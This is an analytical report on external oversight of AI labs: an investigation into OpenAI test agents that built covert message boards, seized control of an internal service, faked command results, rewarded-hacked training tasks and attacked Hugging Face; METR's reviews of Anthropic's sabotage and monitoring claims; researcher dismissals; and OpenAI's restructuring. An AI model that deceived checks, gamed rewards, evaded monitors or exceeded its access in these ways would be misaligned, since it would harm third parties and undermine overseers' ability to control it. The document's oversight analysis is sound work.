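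The most important disagreement is about whether agents falsified the records. The outside investigators found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had made a command appear to produce a false result. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read different logs from the transcripts it shared, or if OpenAI means only that no agent altered an entry after it had been written. The investigators could not raise the question in their report because they had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. The question needs an answer because OpenAI's plan for preventing another incident relies heavily on monitoring what agents do and write.

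Both reports find little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automatic scorers and security checks. The clearest exceptions were agents that gave malicious code an innocent description when they submitted it to Hugging Face. The general finding supports a claim that suits OpenAI, and readers have more reason to believe it from people OpenAI did not pay.

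Even so, the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, and the same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that they did not notice for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. They cannot rule out that it misled them deliberately. Findings based on simple counts, such as the number of agents on the board, are therefore more reliable than those about motives.

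### What OpenAI revealed about itself

OpenAI's own report contains the facts most damaging to its management. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Staff responding to a monitoring alert on 27 June traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an internal service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

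On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders shut it down, rebuilt it with new restrictions and allowed cyber tests to resume on 7 July. By 8 July agents had set up another message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the first one, and admits that some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

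Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, people at OpenAI had the power to stop the tests and enough information to consider it, while Hugging Face had neither. Nobody from outside has published an assessment of OpenAI's decisions about the tests, because the agreement did not let the investigators examine them. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing these decisions, but it chose which details to include. It does not say, for example, why the staff on call thought the test could continue.

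OpenAI also says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and that in early experiments the safeguards in its public products made such behaviour over 100 times rarer. The investigators' scope did not include these claims either, though they would be good reasons to trust OpenAI's repairs if confirmed. OpenAI did hire the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, as part of a group of experts assisting its lawyers.

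### How the terms score

The six ASPIRE requirements from Anderljung and colleagues give a rough way to grade the arrangement.

| Requirement | What the investigators had | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Unredacted reasoning from about 1,300 agents, but no use of the main model | Good, after a slow start |
| Searching attitude | Freedom to test whether OpenAI's data was complete and to look for deception | Very good |
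| Proportionality | Three people and six days for an incident OpenAI calls the first of its kind | Poor |
| Independence | No fee, but OpenAI set the dates, supplied the data and could redact | Fair |
| Resources | Plenty of computing power and very little time | Fair |
| Expertise | Deep knowledge of how AI agents behave, with less coverage of network security | Good |

Proportionality gets the lowest grade mostly because the investigation's scope left out how training produced models that behave like this, which anyone who wants to prevent a repeat needs to know. OpenAI reports that cheating increased over the training runs that led to the incident, and that training sometimes rewarded it. For instance, one agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. The outside investigators could not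 examine whether such cases were typical.

The investigators ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts. Because of the time limit, they could not read much of the analysis from some of these searches, including those on large joint projects and on evading security checks.

A stricter reviewer might rate the investigation's independence lower, because OpenAI could have ended it after two days, refused the larger dataset or redacted more heavily, and the investigators could have done little except complain. OpenAI treated them much better than the terms required. Another company could copy the same terms and allow a far weaker investigation, so the good result was due more to OpenAI's conduct in August than to the agreement.

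The investigators' one source of leverage was their freedom to describe what they had not seen. OpenAI supplied the larger dataset after they wrote that their evidence covered only a minority of the attack. Its motive may have been scientific, but a company that wants a reassuring report has an obvious interest in getting a sentence like that removed.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

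A week later they published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say that they acted within the company's norms as they then stood. Each describes a different situation:

- Korbak says he tried to follow the rules on dealing with outsiders while OpenAI was still working them out. The investigation had no precedent, and close communication was essential to building trust.
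- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable to monitors. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked for the access to end, that the IT department failed to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident she told the executive within minutes.

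They also deny leaking information to the press about a new model design that would be harder to monitor. They write that such a leak would have harmed their own work.

Korbak claimed on social media that OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

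OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found a "breach of trust" and violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

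As of that date, OpenAI had not said which policies the three had broken, what information was involved, who had received it or whether METR had obtained anything it should not have. The letter mentions a rumour about a board-level memo, but the three say nobody had put that allegation to them. Employers often keep such details private, partly because a dismissed employee may sue, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence either way.

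Korbak's account and OpenAI's could both be true. OpenAI negotiated with the investigators over individual quotations, and if Korbak had given them material outside that process, the company could regard it as a serious breach of confidentiality. He could then truthfully say that he had lost his job over how he talked to METR. But if the rules really were unfinished, immediate dismissal was a harsh way to settle what they meant. Outsiders would need to see the policy and the messages to decide between these possibilities.

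Wang's case fits the claim of retaliation less well, since by her own account OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was the executive's email. She warned more broadly that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be next. Her colleagues may have feared this, but her own dismissal is poor evidence for that warning.

### Why investigators need staff who can talk

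Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and needed help from staff there at almost every stage. They learned from OpenAI that their first transcripts had come from a search for signs of intrusion, which helped explain why so much was missing. A researcher helped them examine nearly 19 million other entries in the same part of the system and confirm that these were not messages. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions, which the investigators used to check their own reconstructed timeline.

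The investigators also learned things in conversation that lay beyond the agreed scope. Several researchers told them that the models had been building unauthorised message boards since at least May. Another pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why they followed one another's instructions so readily. Outsiders can't request a log they don't know exists. An employee who mentions it can save them days, which in a six-day investigation may decide whether they find anything.

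An employee who fears dismissal can comply with every formal request and still be of little help. A cautious employee would answer only what the investigator asks, send each reply to a lawyer first and never mention a related file, and the company would still be honouring its agreement. Even the ongoing, employee-like access that Sam Altman promised independent evaluators in September has this problem, because evaluators with a badge and a login still have to learn where to look.

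The fear does not depend on OpenAI's motives. Even if all three researchers broke important rules, their former colleagues still do not know which conduct broke them, so the safest response is to avoid outsiders altogether. California's new whistleblower protections would not reassure them much, since the law does not cover talking to an outside evaluator such as METR.

OpenAI does need to be able to punish real leaks. It was willing to show outsiders unredacted transcripts because it could control what information left the company, and without that control it would probably give fewer people access. This need is compatible with the proposal by Korbak and colleagues that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI could name the staff who may speak to an evaluator, list what they may not share and say who decides doubtful cases. Such rules would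 remove any excuse for breaking them and give employees who followed them a defence against later accusations.

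## METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety claims

Anthropic regularly publishes arguments that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and since October 2025 it has invited METR to check them. METR has so far agreed that the risks are low, but it has also found serious faults in the reasoning. The public cannot see some of the evidence that most influenced METR's judgement.

### How a risk report reaches "low"

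*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) was the company's first full argument of this kind. It concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR read redacted and unredacted drafts before publishing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

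Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is much longer and covers the models from February to July. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions, makes eight claims.

Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm unnoticed. As for the models' inclinations, it expects little harm from the faults it knows about or from hidden faults that appear only in certain circumstances, and it thinks a severe hidden fault that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. It thinks safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe in most cases, but would be only "somewhat likely" to do so if a hidden fault affected everything the model did. It also claims that it has considered the right dangers and that there is little risk of somebody building in a fault on purpose.

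Anthropic supports each claim with its own evidence. To argue that a severe hidden fault is very unlikely, it cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, how it trained these models, and its alignment test results.

The argument works roughly like multiplying probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, a 20% chance that it is capable of catastrophic harm, and a 30% chance that the safeguards fail. If these chances are independent, the overall risk is 0.3%. But a model that can fool an alignment test may also be good at fooling a monitor. If the safeguards always failed against a capable, faulty model, the risk would be 1%. Anthropic uses words such as "unlikely" for most of these steps, so readers cannot calculate the overall risk themselves.

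Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong. Models might be better at covert action than it believes, their abilities might jump suddenly as they grow, and they might recognise tests more often than it thinks. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

### The March pilot and the May report

In March 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and restrict AI agents inside the company. Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available to answer questions. METR (2026) reports that he found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. None severely undermined the main claims in the company's report on Claude Opus 4.6, its leading model at the time. A larger team would probably have found more vulnerabilities, since Rein was one person working for three weeks and examined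 only part of the defences.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments, and it accepted two of the conclusions partly for its own reasons. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. It considered some of the supporting claims weak, and relied partly on the fact that the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

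The other review examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that earlier research had shown people estimate such things badly in surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of its own later tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

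Evidence of this kind arrives after a release, so it can show that Anthropic was right, but the company did not have it when it made the decision. In response to this review, Anthropic planned changes to the public report. METR expected the company to make them and published a second review that took them into account.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, extended the work beyond Anthropic to include Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without the company's knowledge or control. All four companies let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and could decide which of its confidential evidence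 METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public version.

METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. It also thought that models at the time would have struggled to defeat the companies' monitoring.

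OpenAI's Hugging Face incident soon showed a different weakness. OpenAI's staff received an alert about the agents in June but let the test continue. Reviewers who check only whether a monitor catches bad behaviour will miss such a failure. METR had already planned another round of assessments to start within a few months, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

### The October review

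Anthropic's August report raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", as a security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Two months later, METR published its opinion of the new rating.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public one. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review but did neither. METR says the company's comments led to minor changes and did not alter any conclusion.

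METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low in July. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

This reason for agreement is uncomfortable because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable. In the invented example above, raising the chance that a model is capable of catastrophic harm from 20% to 100% multiplies the overall risk by five if nothing else changes. The October verdict therefore holds for the July models but offers little reassurance about later ones. METR would need better evidence that a much more capable model has good inclinations, or that the safeguards work, before accepting the same rating for it.

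Jurkovic and colleagues did not think Anthropic had such evidence. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If the methods cannot distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, Anthropic could honestly publish much the same report about either.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

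Anthropic does not seem to have replied publicly to the review. But five days before the review appeared, the company announced a much deeper arrangement with METR, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect to work under different terms in future.

### What readers of a public report can judge

A careful reader of the public version can follow the eight claims, look for gaps between them and see when a rating changes. Anthropic also admits embarrassing problems. The same security blogger points out that one of Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological risks had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses other admissions, including a case where agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and without restrictions.

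Readers cannot judge how well the monitoring works, because that depends partly on the redacted examples. They can tell from a redaction that evidence exists, but not whether it helps or harms the company's case. Here the redacted evidence harmed the case, and the public knows this only because METR was free to mention it.

Anthropic used its redaction rights much more heavily in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR had extensive access to private data and shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rivals move faster. METR was free to disclose that redactions had been made, and it published a table of the important evidence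 it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR used the same access to write its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Readers have to trust either METR or Anthropic on whether the models crossed it.

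Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, thinks outside evaluators should ask for less of this trust. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify cleanly, so evaluators should focus on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy methods that work, and scientists outside the industry could join the debate over standards. Publication would also expose poor evaluators, because readers who see only a verdict can't tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one.

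Cotra's argument is persuasive for evidence about safeguards and incidents. It is harder to apply to the November assessment, because the secrets the public would need to check METR's judgement might also help rivals build more powerful models. Even she accepts that evaluators will have to leave some things out.

### What the chief executives promised

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now". The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Gyges (2026) quotes the promise in full in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* before attacking it.

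Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic began keeping its promise within about a month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive the new access and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture are also evaluators, and Anthropic is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment,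 though Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that their earlier search for cyber incidents had missed. It contained the last of the four break-ins that Anthropic found in its own tests. Anthropic might not have found this incident if it hadn't had to prepare the records for an outside reviewer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

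### Making the reviews regular

The March pilot and the OpenAI investigation were short and narrow in scope. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, sets out seven questions that a company and its evaluators need to settle in order to have a lasting arrangement.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, restrictions on those agents, alignment of the models | At least all three |
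| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | The same access as employees who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
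| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of these in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, or the government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually the government |

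The recommendation on monitoring covers whether staff review alerts and pass them to the right people, the step that failed at OpenAI in June. Continuous access is also useful for a verdict like METR's in October, which may stop being true as soon as the company trains a better model.

Charnock's group recommends that the developer have only a narrow right to remove sensitive information from what the evaluator publishes. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions. METR did say this in November, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information, which is a wider right than the paper recommends.

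Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. This was the best existing practice when Brundage and colleagues wrote, in January 2026, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. At the second level, which they set as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole organisation. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

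The October review probably belongs at the first level, since its only evidence was a document Anthropic wrote. The November assessment is closer to the second. But the scale mostly measures how much auditors have to trust the company, and an honest company can still have poor tests. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let auditors choose their own measures of safety instead of only confirming the results of the developer's measures.

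### Invitations, secrets and bad findings

METR needs Anthropic's permission to do its reviews, and the terms have changed from one review to the next. The companies had no editorial control over the May report. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, relying mainly on information from Anthropic, which could edit the summary. In October, Anthropic had a veto. In November, it could redact the evidence but could not stop METR from disclosing that it had done so. Readers therefore have to check the terms of each review before deciding how much weight to give a favourable verdict.

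Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacks independence and staff, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

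The ties are a real problem, but METR's record suggests that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. It caught the miscounted survey answer, severely criticised the August report and disputed the company's view of its own threshold. Gyges's criticism of METR's lack of authority is stronger. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Brundage and colleagues suggest partial remedies for auditors in general, such as disclosing financial relationships, requiring waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and setting standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor.

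Six people are also very few for this much material. At one minute per transcript, they would need more than 600 working years to read the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, and nearly 13 years to read the 9.2 million that its first scan flagged. They will have to rely on AI for most of the reading, as the investigators at OpenAI did. More evaluators would help, if enough qualified people exist. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

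Companies have a legitimate reason to be cautious about sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. In March 2026 thieves stole a key to METR's account for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes that they obtained no sensitive information in either incident, but calls both near misses and has increased its spending on security. These incidents are an argument for embedding evaluators with the developer, because secret documents can then stay on its premises. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators on site may see trade secrets by accident, and suggest supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they take home.

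METR thinks the July models may have crossed an early warning threshold, but Anthropic set that threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it and chooses what to do next. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, criticised the company for abandoning its earlier commitment to pause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

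Flexibility may be sensible when nobody knows how to measure the danger well, but it leaves a bad review with no fixed consequence. Charnock and colleagues propose sending serious or unresolved concerns to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and to a government if the company's oversight fails. They also propose that the developer publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and report regularly on its progress. Under this proposal, Anthropic could still refuse to act on a warning from METR, but it would have to do so publicly.

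## Nonprofit groups, two attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

In October 2025, under pressure from dozens of nonprofit groups, the attorneys general of California and Delaware got binding terms from OpenAI. One term protects the power of a committee at OpenAI's nonprofit parent to halt a model's release. The attorneys general had this leverage because a charity controls OpenAI. METR, by contrast, can criticise Anthropic but cannot require anything of it.

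### Why charity law reaches model releases

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and was entitled to any profits above a cap on investors' returns.

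A charity has no shareholders to sue directors who neglect its purpose, but a state attorney general can sue them instead. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises any charity that does business or holds assets in the state, wherever it is incorporated.

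As long as the nonprofit controls the company, its directors owe a legal duty to the mission when they oversee decisions about which models are safe to sell. If they released a dangerous model for commercial reasons, an attorney general could sue them. The case would be hard to win, because judges seldom overrule directors who have considered a question in good faith. Without the nonprofit's control, though, an attorney general could not bring such a case. A public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, normally has to balance that purpose against its shareholders' interests, and only shareholders can sue if it fails to.

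### The 2024 plan and its opponents

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that its nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and spend its money on health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review in October in response to news of the plan. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating.

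The plan's opponents wanted different things. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had been asking Bonta since January 2024 to examine whether OpenAI still behaved like a charity. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, told The Markup (2025) that the nonprofit's board exercised no meaningful authority over the business, and that the control the nonprofit would give up was worth at least $30 billion. In April 2025 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 groups led by the San Francisco Foundation, petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. Later that month former OpenAI employees, AI researchers and legal scholars published an open letter under the name Not For Private Gain, asking both attorneys general to stop the plan and keep the nonprofit in charge.

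Much of their evidence came from OpenAI's past statements. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved" for the nonprofit to govern. Twelve former employees said in a brief filed in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that its leaders had used the promise of nonprofit control to recruit staff. In June the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of documents on subjects including the outside business interests of Altman and the directors.

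This evidence clearly shows what OpenAI had promised, but it is much weaker on whether nonprofit control had ever made a model safer. The nonprofit's most dramatic use of its power was dismissing Altman in November 2023, but he returned within a week.

### The change of plan in May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC after all. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. Ten days later OpenAI (2025) told Bonta in a letter that it had complied with the law throughout and that many of the petition's legal arguments would "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

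The campaigners were not satisfied, because OpenAI still intended to remove the profit caps. Not For Private Gain sent the attorneys general a second letter on 12 May. Public Citizen later asked them to reject a proposal to give the nonprofit a stake worth $100 billion, arguing that the whole enterprise had long functioned as a for-profit company (*Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*).

OpenAI needed a settlement because SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had promised it $40 billion, and half of that depended on the restructuring. An attorney general could therefore put $20 billion at risk just by threatening to object.

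### The subpoenas

While the attorneys general were still deciding, OpenAI subpoenaed several of its critics as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that received subpoenas.

Encode is a small group that campaigns for AI regulation. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena from OpenAI to his home at dinner time. He said OpenAI demanded his private messages about SB 53 with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI had asked his group for a list of the journalists, congressional offices and others it had spoken to about the restructuring.

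OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk. He said this raised fair questions about who funded the group and whether it had coordinated with Musk, and that subpoenas were a normal way to get answers. Encode and the Midas Project said that Musk did not fund them, and Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

Kwon's explanation covers part of what OpenAI asked for. Encode had taken a side in the case, and a litigant may reasonably ask who funds its opponent's allies. It is less clear how messages about a state safety bill, or a list of journalists, related to Musk's claims. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great". Whatever OpenAI intended, a group with a few staff has to pay a lawyer to answer such a demand, and people who had spoken to it in confidence had reason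 to worry.

### What the signed agreement says about releases

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after Jennings had issued a statement of no objection and Bonta's office had signed an agreement with the company. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these terms on safety:

- **Mission first.** On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
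- **Approval.** The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee gets "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions relating to safety and security, under a contract between the two organisations.
- **Power to halt.** The committee can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- **A separate chair.** The committee's chair, at first the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the PBC. He can attend all of its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
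- **Notice.** The nonprofit must warn the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority.

The committee can therefore overrule a chief executive who approves a release against internal advice. But this veto belongs to directors of OpenAI's own parent organisation, and neither attorney general can stop a release directly. The attorneys general can only go to court, and only if they think the directors have broken their duties or the agreement.

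The committee already had most of its power, but the attorneys general made that power much harder for OpenAI to take away. The Decoder reported in 2024 that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release over security concerns. The agreement describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice", and Fortune (2025) reports Kolter's view that the agreements largely confirmed his committee's position.

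The limits of the committee's authority are unclear. For its full authority, the agreement refers to a September 2024 board document that OpenAI has not published. Bonta is entitled to a copy of the contract that creates the approval right, but the public is not. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which decisions count as matters of "safety and security". The committee's oversight covers development as well as deployment, but the agreement mentions halting releases without specifying whether the committee can stop a test or a training run.

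### Demands and results

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure with the 2024 plan and the final outcome. The table covers the main protections the group wanted to keep.

| Protection | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The mission outranks profit | No | Only on safety and security |
| The nonprofit controls the business | No | It alone appoints the PBC's directors, and its committee approves safety decisions |
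| Attorneys general can oversee OpenAI | No | Yes, over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the terms of the agreements |
| Most directors are independent | Not required | Required, but the PBC's board judges who is independent |
| The nonprofit governs AGI | No | No |
| OpenAI would stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious rival close to AGI | Not by default | Kept as a published principle, but not in the PBC's legal charter |
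| The nonprofit receives profits above a cap | No | No. It holds 26% of the company, then worth $130 billion, and may receive more shares |

The group called the result a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan but still contrary to OpenAI's mission. It also objected to the terms of the extra shares, which the nonprofit receives only if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. These terms give the directors who can delay a release a reason to favor releasing sooner.

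Public Citizen got less of what it wanted. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reports that other critics saw many ways for the for-profit company to end up in charge.

### What the campaign changed

The attorneys general would probably have sought some of these terms without any campaign. Charity regulators routinely make sure that a charity gets a fair price for its assets and keeps to its purpose. Jennings opened her review six months before the open letter and hired an investment bank to study the deal. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta listed OpenAI's promise to stay in California among the concessions. That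 promise mattered to the state's economy and had little to do with AI safety.

OpenAI also had its own reasons to keep the nonprofit in control. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover bid from Musk. The nonprofit's power to appoint every director is also a good defence against a hostile buyer.

The campaign most plausibly influenced the terms specific to AI. The open letter's organisers had stressed the promise to assist a rival, which appears in the OpenAI Charter, and the December plan did not mention it. A lawyer in Jennings's office later called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got". The campaigners also supplied a detailed account of which safety protections would disappear, which a charity regulator might not have assembled alone. But Jennings says that she and Bonta prompted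 the May reversal, while OpenAI also credits civic leaders. Nobody has published the negotiating records that would show how much each contributed.

### Has the committee used its powers?

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He reported no pushback from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) treats this as evidence that OpenAI is complying with the term on halting releases. However, Kolter did not name the models or say why they were delayed or for how long. Because the committee is older than the agreement, some of the delays may have happened before the attorneys general were involved.

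In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done poorly in alignment tests and was more inclined to deceive than earlier models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral". It is unclear whether the committee had any role in it.

OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but it has not said whether anyone told the committee about the message boards in May or the alert in June. Whether the committee was told matters more than its record on releases, because the agents did their damage during testing. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed addressed their October letter partly to this committee.

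The committee may not have the staff to find such problems itself. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works for them full time. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, treats staffing as the Foundation's responsibility. The signed text requires the PBC to provide, free of charge, whatever people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. The nonprofit's board makes the final decision if the two disagree, so it can demand staff if the committee lacks them. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC "ensures safety".

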